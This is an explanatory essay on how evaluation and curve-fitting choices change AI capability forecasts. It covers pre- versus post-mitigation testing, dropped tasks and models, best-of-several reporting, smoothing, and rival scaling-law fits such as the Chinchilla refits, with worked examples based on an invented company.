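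A company may also test a model but leave out its most dangerous version. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and a test of dangerous ability may count a refusal as a failure. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) showed how much a model's ability to answer can differ from its willingness to comply. They gave four leading models of the time about 400 multiple-choice questions on chemistry relevant to weapons, worded mildly enough that the models almost never refused. OpenAI's o1 answered 70–75% correctly. They then had another model rewrite the questions as open requests and kept the 39 that a safety filter flagged as unsafe. o1 complied with only 10–15% of these.

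Thirty-nine requests is a small sample, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance. Someone who gets around the refusals, or steals the model and trains them away, gets the knowledge that the higher figure reflects. Testing the safety-trained version therefore gives only a lower bound on what an attacker could do. It can also distort the trend. If each new model refuses more than the last, measured ability may level off while the underlying ability keeps rising, and the forecast will predict capabilities later than they arrive.

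Testing the safety-trained version is still the right way to find out what ordinary users can get from a product. Bowen and colleagues want companies to report results for models both with and without safety training. When they reviewed company practice in early 2025, OpenAI had done so for o1, while Google had reported results only for the safety-trained version of Gemini 1.5. Outside evaluators also mostly tested safety-trained versions, possibly because companies gave them no access to the others.

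### Tasks removed from the test

An evaluator has good reason to remove a task if its instructions are confusing, its scoring program has a bug, or a model can pass it by cheating. METR gave reasons like these when it removed 15 tasks in January 2026, and it also revised 53 and added 73. Estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Lower estimates for old models and higher ones for new models shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. Four doublings would take 660 days at the old rate and 524 at the new one, a difference of four and a half months.

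The new doubling time is just inside the old 95% interval of 129 to 211 days, but this is only limited reassurance. As METR pointed out, that interval describes how much the estimate might move with an entirely new set of tasks, and most of the tasks had stayed the same. METR thinks the added tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for choosing them. The slightly different set of models may also have contributed to the change. Outsiders can examine the change because METR published both sets of results.

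Difficulty was also the reason for the omissions in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), an early example of a company forecasting a model's abilities in advance. OpenAI used HumanEval, a test of 164 short programming problems in Python. It extrapolated from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and registered its predictions before GPT-4 finished training. The equation was

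−mean(log(pass rate)) = α · C^(−k)

where C is training compute, and α and k are positive numbers estimated from the smaller models. As compute grows, the right side shrinks towards zero and the pass rate approaches 100%.

The equation fails if a small model never solves a problem, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity and one such problem makes the whole average minus infinity. OpenAI therefore limited the fit to problems that every model solved at least once when given many attempts. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and divided the rest into six groups by how well smaller models had done on them. It then plotted the results for the third-easiest group, where its prediction was very accurate. If the groups were equal in size, the chart covered about 25 of the 164 problems.

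OpenAI covered the other five groups in one sentence, with no figures. It wrote that the predictions "performed almost as well", except mainly that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. It said it chose the charted group because it could accurately estimate several smaller models' pass rates on those problems, which is a fair technical reason. Registering the predictions was also a safeguard, because OpenAI could not adjust them after seeing GPT-4's results. But readers can't tell how large the miss on the easiest problems was or what "almost" meant for the other groups, which five more small charts would have shown.

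The hardest problems matter most for a safety forecast. A developer who used this method on a test of attack skills could predict how reliable a large model would become at things that small models sometimes manage, but not when a model would first do something that no small model had ever done. Leaving the hardest problems out of the average also makes the model look stronger on the test than it is, so a forecast of when it will reach a given score would be too early.

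When an evaluator shortens a test, readers need to know how. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological abilities, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) ask evaluators to state how many items they used, how many are in the full test, and how they chose the items.

### Small models and early checkpoints

In controlled experiments, researchers often drop points before they fit a scaling law. Very small models may not follow the trend that larger ones do, and neither may an early checkpoint, which is a copy of a model saved partway through training. Li and colleagues list several well-known papers that did this:

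- Henighan and colleagues (2020) dropped their smallest models.
- Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) and Hilton and colleagues (2023) left out early checkpoints.
- Muennighoff and colleagues (2024) removed models that did badly because they had too many parameters or had repeated their training data too often.

To see how much such choices matter, Li and colleagues refitted three sets of data after removing different models. Their own set covered models from 12 million to 1 billion parameters. They used each fit to predict the best ratio of training data to model size, which developers need to plan a large training run. The usual rule of thumb, from Hoffmann's work, is about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. Keeping only models of up to about 100 million parameters shifted the predicted ratio substantially.

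In another refit, Li and colleagues kept only models trained on at most 18 tokens per parameter, and the fit predicted a best ratio below 18 for large training runs. When they instead kept only models trained on at least 22, it predicted a ratio above 22. Each prediction fell on the same side of 20 as the data they had kept, so a researcher who had tested only one side could have mistaken the result for a discovery.

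They also tried adding checkpoints from partway through training, then dropping those from the first 10%, 20% or 50% of it. The extra points only sometimes made the fits more stable. Li and colleagues include a question about dropped points in their checklist for scaling papers. Readers could not check the answer for most existing papers, because only 17 of the 51 surveyed had released their scores or checkpoints.

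Dropping early models from a date forecast makes the line follow the recent rate of progress more closely. The crossing date comes earlier if progress has sped up, as it did for the invented company, and later if it has slowed. Dropping them is legitimate when a known change, such as a new training method, makes the old models a poor guide. It is much less convincing when the only evidence of a change is that the old points don't fit.

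*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) is a good example of how to report an exclusion. Five of the 245 training runs used to recheck Hoffmann's scaling law had losses up to 70% higher than runs with similar compute. All five had used fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, about a fiftieth of the usual amount, but Besiroglu and colleagues did not know why the losses were so high. They reported that they had left the five runs out of their main fit, and they compared their equation with Hoffmann's both with and without them. The advantage of their equation, measured by log-likelihood (a score for how well an equation fits the data), was 42 without the five runs and 43 with them, so readers who disagree with the exclusion can see that it did not change the main conclusion.

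Hoffmann's group had published its runs as coloured dots on a chart, so Besiroglu and colleagues had to work out each run's size and compute from the position of its dot, and its loss from the colour. They found that one of the published confidence intervals was about 50 times too narrow, and one of the original paper's lead authors traced this to a fitting program that had stopped too early. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) later recovered 115 points from another of Hoffmann's charts and also got an interval more than 40 times as wide as the published one. Its central estimate agreed with Hoffmann's main finding that data and model size should grow together. A table of the runs would have made the error far easier to find.

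### The best of several runs

A developer can also test a model several times, or test several versions of it, and publish only the highest score. If the versions are equally good, luck determines which one scores highest. On average, the published score is too high by 0.56 standard errors with two tries, 1.16 with five and about 2.0 with 27.

Before Meta released Llama 4 in 2025, it tested 27 versions on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores. Companies could see their results in private and did not have to publish the scores of versions they decided against. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports the 27 Meta versions, along with 10 from Google, based on a sample of the site's comparisons collected from January to March.

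To measure the effect of luck alone, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model to the site under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release, scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

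In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, which ran the site, objected that the scores of the identical copies were within the margin of error. That is true, but picking the higher of two such scores still biases the result upward. LMArena had a stronger objection to the estimated size of this bias. Singh's paper reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another, and LMArena replied that the simulated gain depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions varied. LMArena estimated a gain of 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. The identical copies had margins of about 21 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 11, so the best of 27 such copies would average about 20 points too high. The exaggeration is therefore probably real but modest, and it shrinks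 as votes accumulate.

LMArena also said that new votes after release remove the bias. This is right for the bias that comes from luck, because the new votes measure the winner again. Under its April 2026 policy, the site, now called Arena, still let companies test several unreleased versions and withdraw them, but it marked the winner's score as preliminary until enough new votes had arrived. The losing versions remain unpublished, so outsiders can't tell how many versions were tried for each point on a curve.

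Suppose repeated measurements of a model on the invented company's curve vary with a standard deviation of 0.4 doublings. If the company publishes the best of five measurements for its newest model and a single measurement for each of the others, the newest point will be about 0.47 doublings too high, and the crossing date will move almost two months earlier, to 5.09. If it publishes the best of five for every model, the whole line will rise without changing slope, and the crossing date will be 5.02.

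On a test of dangerous abilities, a company has an incentive to report low scores rather than high ones, because a low score lets it release its model with fewer safeguards. Publishing the worst of five scores for the newest model would delay the crossing date to 5.40. McCaslin and colleagues say the leaderboard practice might spread to safety testing. They ask developers to report the number of runs along with summary figures such as the mean and maximum. The maximum has a legitimate use here, since an attacker can also try many times and keep the best result, but it belongs on a scaling curve only if every model had the same number of tries.

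## Smoothing the data before fitting

Averaging results before fitting a curve can change the forecast, even when the analyst includes every model and every run. Smoothing replaces each measurement with an average of that measurement and those around it. Researchers smooth because single measurements are noisy and an averaged curve is easier to read. This becomes a problem when they fit a line to the averages as if each were an independent measurement.

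### A three-point moving average

The simplest method is a moving average. With a window of three points, each value becomes the mean of itself and its two neighbours:

z(i) = (y(i−1) + y(i) + y(i+1)) / 3

If the measurements have independent errors of equal size, averaging three of them reduces the typical error by 42%, because the errors partly cancel. But neighbouring averages share two of their three measurements, so their errors have a correlation of 2/3. The correlation falls to 1/3 for averages two steps apart and to zero at three steps.

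The invented company's eight models give six averages, because the oldest and newest models each lack a neighbour on one side.

| Release (years) | Measured y | Three-point average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | |
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 2.6 | 3.03 |
| 1.5 | 4.1 | 3.73 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 4.97 |
| 2.5 | 6.3 | 5.90 |
| 3 | 6.9 | 7.37 |
| 3.5 | 8.9 | |

Fitting a line to the averages with the formulas used earlier gives these results:

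| | Eight measurements | Six averages |
|---|---|---|
| Slope (doublings a year) | 2.13 | 2.10 |
| Crossing date | 5.24 | 5.33 |
| Typical scatter around the line | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| R-squared | 0.974 | 0.991 |
| 95% prediction band at the crossing | ±1.70 | ±1.19 |
| Range of dates from that band | 4.52 to 6.14 | 4.82 to 5.97 |
| Chance that a model released at year 5.0 is over the threshold | 24% | 8% |

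R-squared is the share of the variation in capability that the line accounts for. The fit looks better on every measure, even though the company has tested nothing new. The crossing date moves by about a month, but the last row matters more. The safeguards will be ready at year 5.0, and a company that believed the 8% would feel much less pressure to finish them early.

The 8% is wrong because the prediction formula assumes independent errors. As McCulloch notes, econometricians have long known that positively correlated errors generally make the usual standard errors too small.

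A fitted line is a weighted sum of the data, and *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) uses this property to trace how an error at one scale grows with the distance of the extrapolation. Multiplying the original capabilities in order by −1.25, −2, −2.25, −0.75, 0.75, 2.25, 2 and 1.25, adding the results, and dividing by 13.125 gives the smoothed slope. The squares of those eight multipliers add up to 22.375, so the slope's correct standard error is 0.459 × √22.375 / 13.125 = 0.165. The naive calculation on the averages gives 0.101, and the fit to the original measurements had a standard error of 0.142.

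So smoothing has made the slope less certain, although it appears more certain. The same correction widens the prediction band to ±1.88, compared with ±1.70 for the unsmoothed data. Least squares already averages out noise, so smoothing beforehand only takes weight away from the two ends of the record, which carry the most information about the slope.

Smoothing also reduces the newest model's influence on the forecast. If that model had scored one doubling higher, the forecast would have moved 3.7 months earlier without smoothing but only 2.2 months earlier with it. A trailing average, which plots the mean of the latest three models at the date of the newest, is even worse for a safety forecast because it shifts every point half a year later and puts the crossing at year 5.83.

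### Waves from random numbers

Smoothing can also create patterns. Slutzky (1937), in *The Summation of Random Causes as the Source of Cyclic Processes*, took the last digits of numbers drawn in a Soviet government lottery and added them up in overlapping groups of ten. The sums rose and fell in waves, and one stretch of them closely followed an index of English business cycles from 1855 to 1877. Slutzky showed only a small section of a long series beside the index, so the close match is weak evidence about the economy. The waves arose because the groups overlapped, so that one unusually high digit raised ten sums in a row. Statisticians call this the Slutsky–Yule effect. The British statistician Yule arrived at it independently (Mahon and Davies, 2009, *The Meaning of Slutsky*).

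The effect shows up even in the invented data. The eight original measurements switch sides of the fitted line at almost every release, as random scatter tends to. Of the six averages, the first two are above their line, the next three are below it, and the last is above it. A reader who saw only the averages might conclude that progress had slowed in the second year and then picked up again.

### Training curves and checkpoints

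Smoothing is most common in controlled experiments, where researchers track a model's loss during training. A model learns from one batch of text at a time, and some batches are harder than others, so the recorded loss jumps around its trend. *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that this noise made an established curve-fitting method severely unstable until the researchers smoothed the losses.

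A wider smoothing window reduces noise but adds delay. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) used a window of 301 training steps, which cut the variance about thirteenfold but made the smoothed loss lag by about 40 steps. That lag hardly matters in a run of many thousands of steps, but on a chart of eight models, a lag of one point puts the trend six months behind.

Researchers also interpolate between checkpoints to estimate the loss at steps where they didn't measure it. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) worked out how large a model to train on a given compute budget. For one of their three methods, they trained models from 70 million to 10 billion parameters, each for four different lengths of time. They smoothed the training curves with a 10-step window and interpolated them into continuous lines. They then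 found the model with the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute and fitted power laws to the results.

Smoothing has a real purpose here, because the lowest of many jagged curves at any moment tends to be one that has just dipped by chance. But the 1,500 points are readings from a much smaller number of runs; the whole study used just over 400 models. Reading the same curves at 3,000 levels would have doubled the points and added almost no information. An error bar for such a fit has to come from a bootstrap that resamples whole runs, like the one in *Fault-tolerant foundation models* (2026). Dropping individual readings is no substitute, since the readings on either side preserve nearly everything that was lost. (The interval that Besiroglu and colleagues found to be about 50 times too narrow came from another of Hoffmann's methods, and smoothing was not to blame for it.)

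Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, trained models to play video games and classify handwritten digits. Because game scores do not improve as regularly as loss does, they converted each score into the minimum compute needed to reach it. The conversion required learning curves that mostly rose, so they smoothed the curves first. Their software set the amount of smoothing from the standard errors, but they instruct analysts to look at the plots and adjust the settings if necessary. This leaves the same room for judgement as deciding which models to exclude.

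Hilton and colleagues were open about the smoothing, and published their code and data so that others could try different settings. They also warned, under their chart of the best model size for each compute budget, that the points came from a fitted power law. The lines therefore passed through the points automatically, and the match was not evidence that the law fitted well. Few readers would have guessed this from the chart. A later study, *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), replaced the average game score with a variant of the Elo rating used in chess, and found that the rating extrapolated well where the average score did not.

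Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) described their smoothing much more fully in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. Their window covered 5% of the steps so far on either side of each point, so it widened during training. They plotted the smoothed loss over the raw loss, corrected a lag in their logs, and checked that the smoothed values agreed with losses measured on held-out text, which they used instead where they had them. They also trained smaller models from seven random starting points to measure how much the loss varied between runs, and included that variation in their confidence intervals.

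Many papers omit such detail. Li and colleagues found that only 29 of the 51 papers they reviewed described how models were evaluated and checkpoints were chosen.

### Effects on extrapolation

Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) tested in *Signal and Noise* whether averaging improves forecasts. They fitted scaling laws to small language models and predicted how a 13-billion-parameter model would do on 30 tasks. They did this once using each small model's score at its final checkpoint and once using its average score over the last several checkpoints. The scores were based on the probability a model assigned to the correct answer.

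Averaging reduced the prediction error on 20 of the 30 tasks. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the error fell from 7.5% to 3.9%. On HumanEval, the programming test that OpenAI used for its GPT-4 forecast, it rose from 7.7% to 8.9%. The error for the average of all 30 tasks fell from 1.03% to 0.86%. These gains are modest. If averaging were equally likely to raise or lower the error on each task, it would lower the error on at least 20 of 30 independent tasks about 5% of the time. These tasks are not independent, because they share the same models.

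Still, averaging the last few checkpoints of one run is easier to defend than a moving average across releases, which mixes models that differ in ability. The checkpoints are nearly the same model, and testing each of them adds measurements. Heineman and colleagues also note that their method removes only one of many sources of noise.

A related way to get more out of each run is to fit the scaling law to checkpoints from throughout training. *Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models* (2026) cites work by Choshen and colleagues, who found that using these checkpoints made scaling laws substantially more accurate. Li and colleagues found the benefits less reliable. Checkpoints from one run have correlated errors, and *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) gives a general formula for the uncertainty of a fit when errors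 are correlated. The calculation for the invented company's slope is a small example of that formula.

### Averages that hide a dangerous skill

Averaging across tasks can hide a real jump in one skill as well as noise. Suppose the invented company tests 20 skills and reports their average, which has been rising by four percentage points with each release. In the next model, one skill, writing working attack code, jumps from 5% to 85%, and the other 19 do not improve at all. The average rises by 80/20, or four points, so it stays on trend and within the prediction band. The same can happen with the Epoch Capabilities Index or any other score that combines many benchmarks.

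An average can rise smoothly even when the individual skills do not. If 100 skills each jumped from 0 to 100% on a different date, spread evenly over five years, the average would rise by a steady 20 percentage points a year. A forecaster who relied on that trend would predict the average correctly but could be wrong by years about when the one skill that mattered would appear.

Scores can jump suddenly even when the underlying improvement is gradual. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a loss curve can be smooth while a measure with a pass mark changes abruptly. For example, if an attack needs 20 correct steps in a row, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the attack about 1% of the time. The success rate rises to 12% at 90% accuracy per step, 36% at 95%, and 82% at 99%.

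Some researchers conclude that such jumps are artefacts of harsh scoring, and that a measure with partial credit would show steady progress. Li and colleagues describe 2023 work by Schaeffer and colleagues that found this. This gives forecasters a good reason to track success on individual steps as well. The jumps still matter for safety, because an attack harms its victim only when the whole attack works.

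Heineman and colleagues tried a finer measure of this kind, the probability a model gives to the correct answer. On 73% of their benchmarks, it gave a lower extrapolation error than ordinary scores such as accuracy. But safety forecasters still have to convert that probability into a success rate, and the conversion adds error.

Single tasks are often too noisy to predict, which is the usual argument for averaging. But Heineman and colleagues found that some single tasks, including the trivia tests TriviaQA and Jeopardy, were easier to predict than the averages over groups of tasks. They suggest using a single task where it represents the ability better. A single task usually will represent a dangerous ability better, so an evaluator who publishes an average should also publish the scores behind it.

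Averaging over several training runs raises a similar problem, because the one model that a company releases may score well above the average. The prediction interval should therefore include the spread between runs.

### Smoothing without misleading the reader

The statistics software company GraphPad tells its users, "Don't smooth your data." This is the right advice for a curve with one point per released model. A forecaster who wants a smoother picture can draw the average in a pale colour and still fit the line to the original measurements.

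Training curves are a reasonable exception, since a single run supplies thousands of noisy readings and the researcher needs a usable value from each run. Even then, smoothing is harmless only if the report shows the raw points, states the smoothing method and window, and calculates uncertainty from the raw data. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) comes close to meeting these conditions. It plots the observed losses beneath the smoothed curves and states how strongly it smoothed them. It also measures the error of its final fit against the observed losses, after filtering some out, so a misleadingly smooth curve could not lower the reported error.

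A substitute measure should be checked against the measure it replaces. *Predictable Scale* (2025) compared smoothed training loss with loss on held-out text and found that the same training settings minimized both, although their lowest values differed, at 2.28 and 2.04. The smoothed loss was therefore a good guide for choosing settings, but it could have misled anyone checking whether a model had reached a fixed threshold.

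A reader who has only a smoothed chart can do little to correct it. Economists often work with overlapping averages, and *Improved Inference and Estimation in Regression With Overlapping Observations* shows how to convert such a regression into one without the overlap. A cruder fix is to keep only averages that share no data, which for a three-point window means every third one. That would leave the invented company's chart with two points, and because a straight line passes exactly through any two points, there would be no scatter from which to calculate an error bar.

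## Choosing the curve to fit

The invented company fitted a straight line to its eight capability data points, but several other curves fit them at least as closely. Those curves reach the threshold at very different dates or never reach it.

Any two equations that fit the same measurements well must nearly coincide over the range of those measurements. Past the newest point, the data no longer constrain them, and small differences in slope and bend grow the further the curves are extended. That is why the four trends that Moss fitted to METR's time horizons gave such different forecasts.

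### The main forms

The functional form is the type of equation a forecaster fits. In this table, L is loss, x is scale, t is time, y is a score, and H is a task length.

| Form | Equation | Beyond the data |
|---|---|---|
| Power law | L = a · x^(−k) | Each tenfold increase in scale cuts the loss by the same percentage, without limit |
| Power law with a floor | L = E + a · x^(−k) | The loss levels off at E |
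| S-curve | y = K / (1 + e^(−b(t − m))) | The score rises fastest at date m, then levels off at K |
| Exponential | H = H₀ · 2^(t/T) | H doubles every T years |
| Faster than exponential (one version) | H = H₀ · 2^n, where n = ln(1 − αt/T) / ln(1 − α) | Each doubling takes a fraction α less time than the last, and H becomes infinite at t = T/α |
| Broken power law (one break) | L = E + a · x^(−k) · (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−cf) | The exponent changes from k to k + c around scale d |

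Caballero and colleagues proposed the broken power law in 2022 for curves whose slope changes partway along. The parameter f controls how gradual the change is, and researchers can add more breaks, each of which requires three more parameters. With enough breaks, the equation can fit almost any set of past results. But researchers can't use it to predict a break well beyond the data, because such a break has almost no effect on the results so far.

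Similarly, early data provide very little information about an S-curve's ceiling, because the part of the curve well before its midpoint is almost exactly exponential.

### More curves through the same eight points

The company measures capability in doublings of task length, so its straight line already means exponential growth. A quadratic adds one term, which lets the growth rate change. Least squares gives

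y = 1.24 + 1.38t + 0.21t²

The slope of the quadratic rises from 1.4 doublings a year at the start to 2.9 at year 3.5. The quadratic crosses the threshold of 12 doublings at year 4.57, eight months before the line does, which cuts the lead time by 38%, from 1.74 years to 1.07. The two curves never differ by more than 0.37 doublings within the data, but at year 5.24, when the line reaches 12, the quadratic is at 14.3.

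Any extra term improves the fit at least slightly, so the company should check whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce. The squared residuals sum to 1.26 for the line and 0.79 for the quadratic, a reduction of 0.47. Dividing the remaining 0.79 by 5 (eight points minus three fitted numbers) gives 0.158, and 0.47 / 0.158 is about 3.0. If the true trend were straight, a ratio at least that large would occur about 15% of the time (p ≈ 0.15), so the quadratic is not significantly better by the usual 5% standard.

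Even so, the line may be wrong, because the data are consistent with both a modest slowdown and a strong acceleration. The 95% confidence interval for the coefficient of t² runs from −0.10 to 0.53. If we fix the coefficient at the lower end and refit the rest, the crossing comes at year 6.09, compared with year 4.14 at the upper end.

Other forms widen the range further:

| Curve | Sum of squared residuals | Crossing date | Lead time |
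|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1.26 | 5.24 | 1.74 years |
| Quadratic | 0.79 | 4.57 | 1.07 years |
| Shrinking doubling times | 0.73 | 4.35 | 0.85 years |
| S-curve, ceiling set at 13 | 0.99 | 5.80 | 2.30 years |
| S-curve, ceiling set at 11 | 1.17 | Never | None |

In the third row, each doubling takes about 10% less time than the one before. That curve fits best of the five, and it implies infinite capability at about year 6.5. The last curve levels off at a task length of 34 hours. It fits slightly better than the straight line and never reaches the threshold.

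A company that picked the curve with the smallest residuals would expect the crossing eight months before year 5.0, when its safeguards will be ready. I don't think eight points are enough to decide which curve is right. The choice has to rest mostly on outside knowledge, such as whether the test has a maximum score or whether the models have begun to speed up the company's own research. If several curves are still plausible given that knowledge, the forecast should include the date from each.

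### The Chinchilla equation

Researchers who agree on an equation still have to estimate the numbers in it. The best-known case is the 2022 study by Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind. People call its result the Chinchilla scaling law, after the 70-billion-parameter model the team trained to test it. One of their three methods fitted the equation from the first section,

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

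to the final losses of their models, with N for parameters and D for tokens of training data. Training compute C is roughly 6ND, so a larger model leaves less compute for data. For a fixed C, the loss is lowest where

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

Replacing D with C/(6N) then shows that the best model size grows as C^a, where a = β/(α + β), and the best amount of data grows as C^(1−a).

Besiroglu and colleagues recovered the data from a published chart, fitted the same equation to those runs, and got different numbers.

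| | Hoffmann's estimate | Refit | Standard error of refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 | 0.03 |
| A | 406 | 482 | 125 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 | 0.02 |
| B | 411 | 2,085 | 1,293 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 | 0.02 |
| a | 0.454 | 0.513 | 0.02 |
| Best tokens per parameter, at Chinchilla's scale | about 70 | about 20 | |

Hoffmann's other two methods gave about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio the team used to train Chinchilla. So the original paper already contained a sign that something was wrong with the third method.

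The main cause was a small programming choice. To fit the equation, the team minimised a Huber loss, which squares small errors but counts large ones in proportion to their size, so that a few odd runs don't dominate. They averaged this loss over the runs instead of adding it up. This made the numbers so small that the optimiser, the program searching for the best fit, stopped too early.

The optimizer also stopped early in the bootstrap, so each refit stayed close to its starting values and the estimates were all similar. As a result, the published interval for a, from 0.454 to 0.455, was about 50 times too narrow. Error bars shrink with the square root of the number of runs, so, starting from the 240 runs that Besiroglu and colleagues used, that precision would take about 240 × 50², or 600,000 runs, while Hoffmann's team had probably done fewer than 500.

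Rounding also made the fit worse, lowering its log-likelihood by 276, compared with 42 for the early stop. The paper printed β as 0.28, but a comment in its source file gave 0.2849. For a model trained on 100 billion tokens, that difference inflates the data term by about 13%. Any forecast that used the printed equation contains both errors.

The difference between the two fits had little effect on planning training runs, because the other methods supported the 20-to-1 rule. It matters more for forecasting loss. For a model of Chinchilla's size and training data, the original equation (unrounded) gives a loss of 1.92 and the refit gives 1.97. With unlimited model size and data, the predicted losses level off at 1.69 and 1.82, respectively. If a developer had tied a safeguard to a loss of 1.80, the original equation would give a date for reaching it, but the refit would predict that models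 of this kind never reach it.

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) defend the main result in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*. They noticed that the parameter counts in Hoffmann's paper differ from those a standard formula gives for the described model designs, by 7.4% on average and 15.2% at most. They refitted the equation with three versions of the counts, and the best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter each time.

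Schaeffer and colleagues then deliberately distorted the parameter counts. Multiplying every count by the same number changed the best ratio but left it constant across computing budgets. Adding the same number to every count did more harm, because it changes small models' counts proportionally more than large ones'. When they added or subtracted up to 40 million parameters (the smallest model had 42 million), α ranged from 0.20 to 0.48 and the floor E from 1.57 to 1.90. They conclude that the key results withstand sizable errors, which seems fair for the 20-to-1 rule. I would not say the same of the floor, which matters more for forecasting how far the loss will eventually fall.

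### When the method adds its own error

Another of Hoffmann's methods is still popular because it avoids fitting the whole equation. Researchers pick a computing budget, train models of several sizes that each use that budget, and plot loss against the logarithm of model size. They fit a parabola, take its lowest point as the best size, and repeat this for other budgets. They then plot best size against budget on logarithmic axes, fit a straight line, and extend it to recommend a model size for a larger run.

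A parabola only approximates the true curve, which is lopsided unless α and β are equal, so the parabola's lowest point lands slightly to one side of the real one. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, tested this on noise-free data generated from the published Chinchilla equation. The level of the resulting line was off by 0.3% when the model sizes ran from half to twice the best size, and by 4.1% when they ran from a sixteenth to sixteen times the best size. The slope was right in both cases. Training more models over the same range wouldn't correct the error in the level.

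Errors in real experiments can be larger than a few percent. Czech and colleagues read the data points for Meta's Llama 3 off a published chart and fitted them with both the parabola method and the full equation. At the scale of the 405-billion-parameter model, the optimal amount of training data was about 60% higher with the parabola method than with the full equation. They estimate that this would waste 6.5% of the training compute, worth $1.4 million, with a 90% interval from $412,000 to $2.9 million. When they simulated Llama 3 with a narrower range of model sizes and budgets sampled off-centre, the waste was only 0.2%. Most of the real gap seems to come from how Meta's runs were spread out, because the two methods nearly agreed after Czech and colleagues removed data that were badly centred or too flat to show a clear minimum.

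The range of the data also matters when researchers do fit the full equation. In *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained 47 models on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter. They estimated the floor E at 0.17 from only the runs with up to 100 tokens per parameter, and at 1.45 from all the runs. The narrower fit overestimated how much heavily trained models would gain from more data. Even the fit to all the runs did not match the results of the smallest models with long training, so they suspect that the equation is not flexible enough.

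### Starting values, loss functions and near-equal fits

A computer can fit a straight line in one step, but for the Chinchilla equation it has to start from a guess at the constants and adjust them until small changes no longer improve the fit. A different starting guess can lead to a different answer. Li and colleagues tested how much such details matter by changing them one at a time, using the recovered Chinchilla runs, those of Porian and colleagues, and their own models.

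One common shortcut sets α equal to β, which assumes that model size and data should grow together. All three data sets gave results close to Hoffmann's published law with that assumption, but only Porian's did without it. An older equation, from Kaplan and colleagues in 2020, failed, repeatedly giving a single token as the best amount of training data.

Li and colleagues tried five sets of starting values: a grid of 4,500 guesses, the best 1,000 of those, the single best one, 100 random ones, and Hoffmann's published values. On the Chinchilla runs, starting from Hoffmann's values led back to almost exactly the same values, although the full grid found a better fit. A check that starts from a law's published values can therefore reproduce them even when a better fit exists.

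A survey of 51 papers compared two versions of the Huber loss with squared errors and absolute errors. Changing the loss function, the rule for scoring a fit's errors, mattered less than most other choices, but the recommended amounts of data still covered a wide range. Many optimisers gave similar answers, but some settings gave different ones with no clear pattern. Only 28 of the surveyed papers described how they had fitted their curves.

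A more thorough search for the best fit would remove some of this variation but, according to Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) in *Ambiguous Fits*, not all of it. They fitted the Chinchilla equation to four sets of real training runs, including the Chinchilla and Llama 3 data, in the standard way from 3,125 starting points. Then they looked for other fits that matched the data at least as well and kept the ones with the highest and lowest predicted loss at 300 times the largest compute in the data.

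The extreme fits differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the data set, in how much compute they predicted a model would need to reach a given loss. If the compute used in the largest training runs grows fourfold a year, those factors correspond to 1.9 and 3.6 years of growth. All these fits were as good as the one a standard analysis would have published.

Part of the spread arises because the standard methods didn't find the best possible fit. Their fits were 2% to 180% worse. In a separate test on artificial data, Mlodozeniec and Frei used a slower method that can prove how close a fit is to the best. Two curves, both within 1% of the best, still differed by a factor of 74.6 in compute, or about three years at the same growth rate.

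These are the most extreme curves the search could find, and the method doesn't estimate how probable they are. The ranges also leave out the randomness of training, so they are not confidence intervals or prediction intervals. But if compute grows fourfold a year, it will reach 300 times today's level in only about four years, well within the horizon of a safety forecast. A developer who publishes one curve extrapolated that far should at least show the others that fit equally well.

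### How the score changes the curve

A forecaster chooses a score before choosing an equation, and the choice of score also changes what an extrapolation predicts. The 20-step attack in the previous section showed how an all-or-nothing score can make gradual progress look like a jump. Schaeffer and colleagues made that argument in 2023 in response to Wei and colleagues, who had described abilities that were absent in small language models and appeared in larger ones.

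Suppose an answer is ten tokens long, and each tenfold increase in compute halves the chance of getting any one token wrong.

| Compute | Error per token | Average wrong tokens out of ten | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 4 | 0.6% |
| 10 | 20% | 2 | 11% |
| 100 | 10% | 1 | 35% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 0.5 | 60% |
| 10,000 | 2.5% | 0.25 | 78% |

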